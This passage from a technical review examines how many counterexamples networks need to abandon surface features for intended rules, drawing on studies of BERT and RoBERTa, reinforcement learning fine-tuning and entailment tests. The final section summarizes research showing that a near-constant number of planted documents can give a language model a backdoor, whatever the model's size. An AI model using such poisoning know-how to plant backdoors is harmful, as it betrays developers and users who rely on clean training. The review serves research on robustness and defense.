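As hypothesized, the ratio predicts the switching rate better than either feature alone. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, however, the surface feature accounts for nearly all of the ratio's predictive power, probably in part because the surface features varied much more in difficulty than the intended features. The evidence that an obvious surface feature raises the number of counterexamples needed is therefore stronger than the evidence that a hard intended feature does.

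The results were similar when Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with the area under the loss curve, a related measure of how quickly a model learns a feature. With this measure, the correlations for the ratio were −0.64 for BERT, −0.72 for RoBERTa, −0.81 for T5 and −0.56 for GPT-2. By contrast, an LSTM with pretrained word vectors but no other pretraining learned the intended feature in only 11 of the 20 pairs, even when tested on that feature alone. Lovering and colleagues report that most of its tasks needed a counterexample rate of 50% regardless of the ratio.

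At the other extreme, when the intended feature was clearly easier than the surface feature, the pretrained models followed the intended rule without any counterexamples.

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not shown that extractability *causes* a network to use a feature. They only measured the extractability the models already had. To test for causation, they suggest training a model on a related task, such as parsing, to make the intended feature easier to extract, then checking whether the switching rate falls.

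The way the researchers measured the intended feature also makes a correlation more likely. Intended-only sentences were hard to generate, so they estimated MDL(intended) by training the model to tell surface-only sentences from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction the model must learn from the counterexamples. A model that learns it quickly during the measurement will probably also need few counterexamples in the main experiment. The measurement still helps predict which tasks will need more counterexamples, but it is not fully independent of that result.

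### The same relation under reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text and receives a score instead of a correct label. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether relative extractability also matters in reinforcement learning.

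The researchers gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews to continue, and a second model scored how positive the resulting text was. GPT-2 earned more reward for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature, and more for negative text if it didn't. The training set contained 24,576 prompts, and the researchers varied the share of prompts that had only the surface feature. On these prompts, a model that follows the surface rule writes positive text and earns little reward.

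| Intended feature | Surface feature | MDL ratio | Counterexample rate needed for high reward on surface-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces near the start | The prompt begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prompt begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |

These rates correspond to about 12,300, 1,230 and 250 prompts. When the intended features were the most extractable, the model earned high rewards at every rate, including zero. In one of these tasks, the features from the first row switched roles, so "-" became the intended feature and the ratio rose to 5.64.

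The 50% figure probably does not reflect a real switch to the intended rule. At high counterexample rates, the model's reward in that task fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which earns full reward on surface-only prompts without any need to count spaces. Without this task, the evidence that a harder feature needs a higher rate of counterexamples rests on two rates, 1% and 5%, for tasks with similar ratios, and on the tasks that needed no counterexamples.

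The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a small transformer from scratch on a version of Lovering and colleagues' number task limited to the digits 0 to 9. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was 1.01 and the network earned more than 90% of the maximum reward at a counterexample rate of 10%. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last digits, the ratio was 0.29 and the network never passed 90% at that rate on prompts where the rules disagreed. Lovering and colleagues' LSTM needed a rate of only 0.1% for the easy feature. However, the two experiments differ in network, vocabulary and task as well as training method, so they do not show that reinforcement learning needs a rate a hundred times higher.

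Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would discard such models anyway. They got similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a task based on toxic text, although they had to reuse the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one.

### Changing how easy a feature is to use

Experiments on images provide some of the causal evidence missing from the language experiments. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Counterexamples work by lowering the surface feature's predictivity. If the labels always follow the intended rule, making 1% of examples counterexamples lowers it from 100% to 99%. Hermann and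 colleagues also changed availability directly.

In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. The circle was the surface feature and the square the intended one. When both colours were right 90% of the time, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as the circle grew larger. With the circle at four times the relative size, the network relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even when the circle predicted the label less well than the square did. Even that classifier makes some use of a second informative feature.

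They found the same effect in photographs of birds, where the background was the surface feature. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each helped the network classify birds on misleading backgrounds. Since these changes did not alter the relation between background and label, availability itself must have affected which feature the network used. But the experiments did not measure a switching rate, so they support only part of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis.

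Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the feature's scale in the input and *μ* increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% gives *μ* = 1.28 and one of 85% gives *μ* = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature when that feature's scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. Fazla and Hashemi's condition for which feature a network learns first has the same form, a feature's strength multiplied by how well it agrees with the label. A small share of counterexamples barely changes the product in their condition. It has a larger effect in Hermann and colleagues' formula, where lowering the surface feature's predictivity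 from 99.9% to 99% cuts *μ* by about a quarter, from 3.09 to 2.33, though a large enough difference in scale can still outweigh that. In their analysis, a linear network showed no bias towards the more available feature.

Networks sometimes combine two features instead of choosing one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network trained on the CelebA photographs, where hair colour was the intended feature and gender the surface feature. The network's preferred rule was close to "blond and a woman". A ratio of two description lengths does not measure the extractability of such a combined rule.

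### Why the easier feature is learned first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that an easy surface feature can keep a network from learning a harder intended one. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1. The intended rule is XOR, which makes the label 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The surface feature is the third number, which equals the label except in a share λ of examples, so λ is the counterexample rate. The remaining numbers are random. A two-layer ReLU network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of examples.

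The third number is useful by itself. The first and second numbers tell the network nothing about the label unless it combines them. The network starts with small random weights, so at first it has hardly any response to the right combination to build on. Ignoring lower-order terms, the weight on the surface feature changes at each step by an amount proportional to

η(|*w*<sub>surface</sub>| + θ),

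where η is the learning rate and θ is the scale of the starting weights. The corresponding change in the weights for XOR is at most of the order of

η(|*w*<sub>XOR</sub>| + θ/√*d*),

leaving out a factor that grows slowly with *d*. Both weights grow exponentially, but the surface feature gets a head start because its second term is not divided by √*d*. As in Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a small dose of counterexamples does little to slow it down at this stage, because the pull towards the surface feature is proportional to ½ − λ.

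In the next phase, the surface feature suppresses the intended one. An example affects the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. Once the surface rule classifies the ambiguous examples confidently, they have almost no effect, although they make up nearly all the data and would also have helped the network learn XOR. The counterexamples still have a strong effect, but there are few of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for large *d*, the network gets nearly every ambiguous example right and nearly every counterexample wrong, even after training long enough that it would have learned XOR without the surface feature.

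The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the counterexample rate must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant rate, the researchers offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with *d* = 100 and a high enough rate, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, though the network also kept the surface feature.

The calculation follows a single unit. The surface feature stops growing when the pull of the counterexamples balances that of the ambiguous examples, which happens at a confidence of γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). From then on the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and overtakes the surface weight after a time

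τ* = ln(√γ*/*w*<sub>0</sub>) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where *w*<sub>0</sub> is the XOR weight at the start of this phase. The number of training steps is τ* divided by the learning rate. With *w*<sub>0</sub> = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Counterexample rate λ | Time τ* | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | About 250 |
| 1% | 59 | About 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 404 | About 8,100 |

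In this simplified model, the network eventually switches to the intended rule at any nonzero rate of counterexamples, but a lower rate makes the switch take longer. If an experimenter stopped training after 2,000 steps, the network would appear to have a switching rate between 0.1% and 1%, and longer training would lower that apparent rate. Measured switching rates may therefore depend partly on how long the researchers trained the network.

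LaBonte and Muthukumar train their network on new examples at every step, so their result may not apply to repeated training on a fixed data set, where a network can memorise the counterexamples instead of learning the intended rule.

### When there are no counterexamples

Without counterexamples, the training data favour neither rule, so which one a network learns depends on the network and the training procedure. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a task that fits both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings.

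An experiment with multiplication tables shows that a network may also learn neither rule. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Its multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Another group of 120 elements has a table that matches this one in 7,920 entries, or 55%. Researchers trained 100 small networks, differing only in random seed, on only the matching entries. They used the other 45%, where the tables differ, as a conflict test.

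About 4% of the networks learned the first group's table and 6% learned the second's. The other 90% fitted the training entries without learning either table. They were capable of learning one, since earlier work had found that this kind of network can learn the rest of a single group's table from a random 40% of it. But with these two groups, about 45% of the entries in such a sample would be counterexamples to the other table.

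Other pairs of groups gave less even results. With two groups of 24 elements, 6.5% of 10,000 networks learned the first table and 0.5% the second. With a pair of 96-element groups whose tables agreed in 75% of places, the networks only ever learned the table in which the order of the two elements makes no difference. The researchers took this as a sign that networks tend to learn the simpler group, but they found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted the result in every case. Networks that learned the first of the two 24-element tables tended to have smaller weights and a lower training loss than those that learned the second, which fits a tendency towards simpler solutions. However, many networks with an equally low loss had learned neither table.

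When the researchers slightly disturbed the weights early in training, a network could also end up with a different solution. Later disturbances made no difference, even before the network's test answers showed which table it would learn.

The researchers then took networks that had learned the whole first table and trained them further on only the shared entries. About 7% of these networks forgot part of the first table while still getting every shared entry right. A network that has already learned the intended rule can therefore partly lose it when trained further on ambiguous data.

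## Does the network learn the intended rule or only drop the surface rule?

Counterexamples can make a network stop following the surface rule without making it follow the intended one. Jha and colleagues found this in 2020 with number sequences. At low doses of counterexamples, their networks mostly improved on one kind of sequence while getting worse on another. The networks began to use the intended feature only at higher doses.

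### Two phases

The surface feature was the presence of the number 2, and the four intended features were the ones Lovering and colleagues later reused. Each training set started with 200,000 ambiguous sequences, half with both features and half with neither. Jha and colleagues added 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, and they tested all 100 pairings of these amounts. For each intended feature, they trained about three LSTMs per pairing, for a total of 1,191 networks.

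The test set had 10,000 sequences from each of the four cells. It used a different vocabulary from the training set, so memorising particular pairs of numbers did not help. The four accuracies together show what kind of rule a network follows:

| Rule | Both features | Neither feature | Surface-only | Intended-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the surface feature is present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
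| Always 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 if both features are present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 if either feature is present | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 if the intended feature is present | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without counterexamples, the networks behaved like the top row. As Jha and colleagues added intended-only counterexamples, up to about 2,000 (1% of the data), accuracy rose on intended-only sequences and on those with both features, but stayed flat or fell in the other two cells. The networks were moving towards "always 1", changing their answer from 0 to 1 for sequences without a 2 but still not using the intended feature. Above about 2,000 counterexamples, accuracy rose in all four cells together.

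No rule based only on the surface feature can produce that joint rise. A network that uses only the surface feature cannot distinguish an intended-only sequence from one with neither feature, so it outputs 1 equally often on both. Its accuracies on those two cells therefore add up to 100%, and one can rise only if the other falls. The same holds for surface-only sequences and those with both features.

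Accuracy on intended-only sequences can't show by itself whether the network has learned the intended rule. Suppose a network starts with the surface rule and, after a few intended-only counterexamples, answers 1 on 60% of sequences without a 2, whether or not they have the intended feature. Its accuracy rises from 0% to 60% on intended-only sequences but falls from 100% to 40% on sequences with neither feature, so its average over the four cells is still 50%.

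The first phase is hard to explain. With 2,000 intended-only counterexamples, the training set has 102,000 sequences without a 2, and a network that answered 1 to all of them would get the 100,000 labelled 0 wrong. Jha and colleagues describe their rule-based explanation as informal. For a similar number of counterexamples, they suggest that networks learn features that work only in training, such as particular pairs of adjacent numbers. The apparent change of rule may therefore be how a network that has partly memorised its counterexamples responds to unfamiliar numbers.

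### Why the two kinds are not interchangeable

Jha and colleagues also used regression to estimate how each kind of counterexample affects each cell. The coefficients below are for an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of counterexamples, roughly a thirtyfold increase. They show the relative size of the effects and are not percentage points.

| Accuracy on | Effect of more surface-only counterexamples | Effect of more intended-only counterexamples |
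|---|---|---|
| Surface-only sequences | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| Intended-only sequences | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| Sequences with both features | −0.44 | 0.28 |
| Sequences with neither feature | −0.11 | −0.72 |

Each kind of counterexample mainly helps the network with examples of the same kind. If all the counterexamples are surface-only, the rule "1 if both features are present" fits the whole training set as well as the intended rule does (see the table of rules). If they are all intended-only, the rule "1 if either feature is present" fits equally well. The training set needs both kinds to rule out both alternatives.

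The networks sometimes settled on the first of these rules. When the counterexamples were all surface-only and the intended feature was one of the two hardest, the networks never reached high accuracy on intended-only sequences, though they reached perfect accuracy on the other three cells. For the hardest feature in this experiment, two identical adjacent numbers, the networks needed more than a few counterexamples of each kind to learn the intended rule. With 0 or 10 intended-only counterexamples, adding even 100,000 surface-only ones did not change accuracy on intended-only sequences.

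The same feature gives the clearest case of networks dropping the surface rule without learning the intended one. When surface-only counterexamples were as common as sequences with both features, the presence of a 2 predicted almost nothing about the network's answer. But the intended feature predicted much less than it should have, except in some runs with very many intended-only counterexamples. By contrast, when the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the networks learned the intended rule even when sequences with both features outnumbered surface-only ones 10,000 to 1.

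Which kind of counterexample is more useful depends on the purpose. A designer who wants to stop a hiring model from associating a protected attribute with a decision mainly needs surface-only accuracy. A designer who wants the model to recognise the intended feature wherever it occurs needs intended-only accuracy, which surface-only counterexamples did little to improve. Yet most of the data augmentation that Jha and colleagues reviewed used surface-only examples, which are easier to produce. In real language, an intended-only example may have to avoid many surface features at once, and it may be impossible to separate a sentence's meaning completely from its words.

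### Word overlap in textual entailment

The best-known tests on natural language use textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written largely by crowd workers. In 2,419 of those pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of these and does not follow in the other 261. These 261 natural counterexamples make up 0.07% of the training set and 11% of the pairs with complete overlap. About half of them (133) have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a separate rule about negation can account for them.

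McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for the overlap rule. It contains 30,000 pairs with complete overlap, divided into 15 types in which the second sentence follows from the first and 15 in which it does not. BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on MNLI's test set but 0% on pairs such as "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer".

The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs of the same 30 types to the training data, half of them counterexamples, and BERT did very well on HANS. To check whether BERT had merely learned those types, they withheld six types at a time from training. The table shows BERT's accuracy on some of the withheld types.

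| Withheld type | Does the second sentence follow? | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | No | 25% | 97% |
| "The tourists by the actor called the authors" / "The tourists called the authors" | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran" | No | 50% | 100% |
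| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran" | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The top two rows show real transfer, because BERT learned to reject the false conclusion and still accepted the true one. The "unless" result is weaker evidence, even though it looks just as good by itself, because BERT had started to answer "does not follow" for nearly every sentence of that shape, including the ones with "because". McCoy and colleagues explain the passive result similarly. The training set still contained passive sentences with false conclusions, so BERT may have learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

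Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested far fewer counterexamples. Their most effective ones paired a sentence from MNLI with the same sentence after swapping its subject and object, and labelled the second as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these to 297,000 MNLI pairs (about 0.03%, 0.14% or 0.4%) and trained 15 BERT networks on each mixture. On HANS pairs with a swapped subject and object, accuracy was 19% without the additions, 53% with 101 and 100% with 405. On all the HANS pairs that target the general overlap rule and whose second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy rose from 28% without the additions to 73% with 1,215.

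The gains look different when checked for the trade-off that Jha and colleagues describe. The next table compares how often BERT answered "follows" when that was right and when it was wrong. The difference between the two rates would be 0 points for a network that uses only word overlap and 100 for a perfect one.

| HANS pairs | No added pairs: "follows" when right / wrong | Difference | 1,215 added pairs: "follows" when right / wrong | Difference |
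|---|---|---|---|---|
| General word overlap | 96% / 72% | 24 | 77% / 27% | 50 |
| Passives only (part of the row above) | 100% / 99% | 1 | 67% / 87% | −20 |
| Second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first | 99% / 95% | 4 | 85% / 77% | 8 |
| Second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 99% / 87% | 12 | 97% / 82% | 15 |

The improvement on general overlap is real but smaller than the jump from 28% to 73% suggests. It extends to sentence types absent from the added pairs. For example, accuracy on false conclusions from sentences with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented subjects and objects, but that training on MNLI had done little to make it use them for this task.

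In the last two rows, BERT mainly became less likely to answer "follows". On passives it became worse than a network that uses only overlap. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT represents passives poorly. Or it may have partly learned a rule about word order, because in every added pair the two nouns changed places and the second sentence did not follow. With passives, the second sentence can follow even though the nouns change places. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" does mean that the tourists supported the authors. Word order cannot be the whole explanation, since BERT also improved on false conclusions that keep the nouns in their original order.

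Accuracy on MNLI itself was 84% at every dose, so the standard test showed neither the gains nor the losses.

### Diversity of counterexamples

If networks can learn rules specific to the counterexamples they see, the variety of those counterexamples should matter as well as their number. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Diversify Your Datasets* by training BERT on one version of a problem and testing it on another.

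One problem required comparing quantities. For example, "more than 7 years" implies "more than 2 years" but not "8 years". When the training and test numbers both ranged from 2 to 999, BERT became nearly perfect after 100,000 examples. By the standard of Liu and colleagues' inoculation method, the original training data had a gap that the new examples filled. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Its accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and had stopped improving, even though the sentence templates were the same. They suspect that BERT had mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare.

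The other problem concerned sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". New verbs in the test made little difference, but sentence structure mattered. Both kinds of training worked for simple test sentences, but networks trained on simple sentences did worse on complex ones than networks trained on complex sentences. So the kind of variety a training set needs depends on the problem, and a designer may not know in advance which kind that is.

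Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested the effect of variety separately from that of quantity. They used sentence pairs that crowd workers had edited just enough to change the correct label, and sorted them by type of edit. RoBERTa trained on 700 original pairs and 700 pairs edited by inserting words scored 79% on other insertions, compared with 75% after training on 1,400 unedited pairs. But on edits involving negation, it scored 55%, compared with 69% after training on the unedited pairs. When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400, accuracy improved on MNLI, a dataset that supplied none of the training pairs.

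One proposed explanation for the narrow transfer uses a linear model. Suppose several features of a sentence should affect the label but the edits change only one. The others stay the same while the label changes, so they look as uninformative as a surface feature and the model learns to ignore them. The edited pairs also made the overlap problem worse, because high-overlap pairs were even more likely to be entailed than in the original data.

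Real data also contain more than one surface feature, and counterexamples to one can increase errors caused by another. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks on bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark usually agreed with the label. Randomising the background in training made it useless as a cue, but accuracy on photographs with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the helpful background had previously outweighed the watermark in many of them. Accuracy on the worst group, where both cues mislead, still rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

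### Later models, and what remains inside the network

The main entailment experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used BERT, which is far smaller than current models. Nobody appears to have tested Min and colleagues' numbers of counterexamples on a recent model. Later work shows that models newer than BERT still have the overlap problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on HANS after training on MNLI. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 entailment examples. None averaged above 67% on HANS, where a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50%.

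Newer methods have produced modest or mixed results:

- Alavi raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% by training on 12 kinds of automatic rewrites that keep the label the same.
- *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports higher HANS accuracy for LLaMA and Qwen models, mostly from pairs in which the second sentence does not follow. Overall accuracy rose too, so the models were not just answering "does not follow" more often.
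- In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding counterfactual examples written by a language model made models less robust on the English part of a multilingual entailment test, though some other languages improved.

Even a network that passes a conflict test may still compute the surface feature. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied a BERT network that had learned to handle some HANS types from MNLI alone. They made several reduced versions of it, removing different parts each time while preserving most of its MNLI accuracy. Nine attention heads, the components that move information between words, survived in every version, including those that followed the overlap rule. Four of these heads link words that appear in both sentences. Removing the nine heads from the full network sharply lowered its HANS accuracy, whereas it should have managed without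 them if a separate mechanism had replaced the overlap rule. They conclude that the network had built its better rule on top of the overlap computation.

### What a study has to measure

A claim that a network has switched to the intended rule combines two claims, and each needs its own comparison. In a two-label task, let *P*(1 | cell) be the share of test examples in a cell to which the network answers 1. The network uses the intended feature if both of these differences are close to 1:

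*P*(1 | both features) − *P*(1 | surface-only)

*P*(1 | intended-only) − *P*(1 | neither feature)

It has stopped using the surface feature if both of these are close to 0:

*P*(1 | both features) − *P*(1 | intended-only)

*P*(1 | surface-only) − *P*(1 | neither feature)

A network that always answers 1 passes the second pair of comparisons and fails the first. A network that answers 1 only when both features are present passes one comparison in each pair. HANS contains only sentence pairs with complete word overlap, so a study can use it to measure only the first of the four differences and needs other test data for sentence pairs without that overlap.

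The test examples also have to differ from the training counterexamples in ways that matter for the task, such as sentence structure or the range of numbers. For each withheld type, the test needs both cases where the surface rule is right and cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, a result like BERT's 100% on "unless" sentences will look like success. One new test set is probably not enough. Boglioni and colleagues compared seven and found that, after allowing for accuracy on the original task, doing well on one did not reliably predict doing well on another. The relation was positive in some models and negative in others. If the data contain several known surface features, Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading ones.

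## Is it the number of counterexamples or their proportion that matters?

Most papers report a counterexample rate, but the same rate can mean different numbers of examples. A rate of 0.1% is 2 counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' English experiments, 10 in Warstadt and colleagues' and 200 in Lovering and colleagues' number sequences. If ten counterexamples in a training set of 10,000 are enough because of their number, ten may also be enough in a set of 10 million, but if their proportion matters, the larger set needs 10,000.

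The number of counterexamples should matter most to a learner that looks for the simplest account of all its data, while their proportion should matter most early in gradient-based training.

### The cost of listing exceptions

The argument that the number matters assumes an idealised learner that looks for the shortest complete description of its training labels. It can use the surface rule plus a list of exceptions, or the intended rule, which has no exceptions but takes more bits to state. With two possible labels, the list only has to identify the exceptions, because the correct label for each is the opposite of the surface rule's answer. There are C(*N*, *n*) ways to choose *n* exceptions from *N* examples, so the list takes about log<sub>2</sub> C(*N*, *n*) bits.

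| Counterexamples | Training examples | Rate | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 21 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 111 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,136 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2,276 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 803 |

When counterexamples make up a fixed 0.1% of the training set, the number of bits rises roughly in proportion to the number of counterexamples. With the number of counterexamples fixed at 100, making the training set ten times larger cuts their share from 1% to 0.1% but raises the number of bits only from 803 to 1,136.

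The learner should switch once the list costs more than the extra length of the intended rule. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the intended rule is 500 bits longer than the surface rule:

| Training examples | Counterexamples needed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57 | 0.57% |
| 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 0.003% |

The number of counterexamples needed falls slightly as the training set grows, because picking out each exception from a longer list takes more bits. The proportion needed falls by a factor of more than 180. For this learner, the proportion measured on a small training set would greatly overstate the proportion needed on a large one.

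The calculation is closely related to the training loss. In the earlier example with ten counterexamples in 10,000 sentences, the surface rule had an average loss of 0.0079 per sentence. The total over all 10,000 sentences is 79 in natural logarithms. This converts to 114 bits, which is close to the 111 bits in the table. The argument that the number of counterexamples matters therefore amounts to comparing rules by their total loss, which grows with the size of the training set.

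Unlike this learner, real networks do not search through every possible rule, and a large network may have enough spare capacity to memorize the exceptions. The formula can also overstate the space needed to describe the list. If all the counterexamples come from one template, a short third rule may cover them, and a hundred copies of one counterexample take little more space to describe than one.

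### The share of each training step

The argument for proportion starts from the way networks learn. Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce the *average* loss, so if λ is the counterexample rate, the average gradient is

(1 − λ) × (average gradient on ambiguous examples) + λ × (average gradient on counterexamples).

The number of counterexamples affects this formula only through λ, so 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples have the same expected effect on a training step as 100 in 100,000.

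At the start of training, all examples have about equal influence on the weights, so a small λ does little to slow the learning of the surface rule, as in Fazla and Hashemi's condition above. In practice, networks train on small batches, many of which contain no counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues used batches of 16 sentences, so at a rate of 0.1%, a counterexample appeared about once every 62 batches.

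Counterexamples gain influence as the network becomes confident in the surface rule, because an example's pull on the network depends on the probability the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose the network gives the surface rule's answer a probability of 0.999 on every sentence. The combined pull of the 9,990 ambiguous sentences is then 9,990 × 0.001 = 9.99, and that of the ten counterexamples is 10 × 0.999 = 9.99. The counterexamples make up 0.1% of the data but account for half of the total pull. Their share of the data limits their influence mainly at the start of training, while the network is still learning the surface rule.

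### Repeated passes and training length

LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model shows how the two arguments can fit together. In this model, the proportion of counterexamples mostly determines how long the switch takes, while the number seen before the switch varies much less. For each place in the batch, the network sees about 25 counterexamples before switching at a counterexample rate of 10%, 12 at 1% and 8 at 0.1% (the number of training steps multiplied by the rate). So when the rate falls by a factor of 100, training takes about 32 times as long, but the number of counterexamples needed falls by only about two-thirds.

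Unlike that model, most real networks make several passes over a fixed training set, so we also need to count presentations, the number of times the network trains on a counterexample. Over five passes, Warstadt and colleagues' ten counterexamples gave 50 presentations, out of 50,000 for all training examples.

The choice of when to stop training can decide which answer an experiment seems to support. Suppose a researcher has 100 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples and adds ambiguous examples until there are 100,000:

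| Training | Counterexample presentations, set of 10,000 | Counterexample presentations, set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes over each set | 500 | 500 |
| The same number of steps for each (five passes over the smaller set) | 500 | About 50 |

When two training sets contain the same number of counterexamples but one set is twice as large, the apparent effect of proportion depends on how training length is matched. If both networks make the same number of passes through their data, they see the counterexamples equally often, and the lower proportion in the larger set may seem to do little harm. If both train for the number of steps it takes to go through the smaller set once, the network with the larger set gets only halfway through it and never sees about half of the counterexamples, so proportion will seem to matter a great deal.

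Repeated presentations can sometimes replace new examples. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* reports similar accuracy whether a small language model made ten passes over 4,000 sentences or four passes over 10,000, which is 40,000 presentations either way. After four passes over the 4,000 sentences, the model had learned nothing. But each repeat of a counterexample also gives the model another chance to memorise it. Warstadt and colleagues chose five passes because longer fine-tuning was no more effective in their pilot runs.

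### When longer training does not make up for a small share

The strongest evidence for proportion comes from research on how language models learn facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete sentences about these facts.

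A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, given four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the text or less, but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

More training did not help at low shares. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, including about 3,000 presentations of each biography, and its accuracy was still near zero. If only the number of presentations mattered, halving the share would double the training needed. That was roughly true at shares above 40%, but below that the required training grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice the amount predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher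 shares.

Gu and colleagues explain the result by limited capacity. A small model cannot store everything, so minimizing its average loss means using its capacity on whatever lowers that loss most. When biographies are a small part of the data, the model lowers its loss more by improving its predictions of web text. For a larger model, biographies become worth storing at a smaller share of the data. Consistent with this, models learned more biographies in total when the researchers removed some at random, which let the others appear more often.

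The effect extends beyond learning facts. The researchers also took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced its documents about slopes with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Although one rule covered every example, a 70-million-parameter model improved suddenly once the examples' share of the data passed a threshold.

Capacity was probably much less of a constraint in the fine-tuning experiments on counterexamples. RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters, and Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned it on only about 10,000 short sentences. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found are also far higher than the counterexample rates that made RoBERTa-base switch. Gu and colleagues' results are more relevant to adding counterexamples to pretraining data, where they compete for capacity with everything else the model could learn.

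### A near-constant number across model sizes

Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in a model's training data, instead supports the view that the number matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. The number of planted documents needed was nearly the same whatever the size of the data set. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

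In the main experiments, the larger models trained on larger data sets, so model size and dilution rose together. If larger models learn from fewer examples, their size could have offset some of the dilution, though Souly and colleagues also varied the ratio of planted to clean documents in smaller experiments. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours in one experimental setup.

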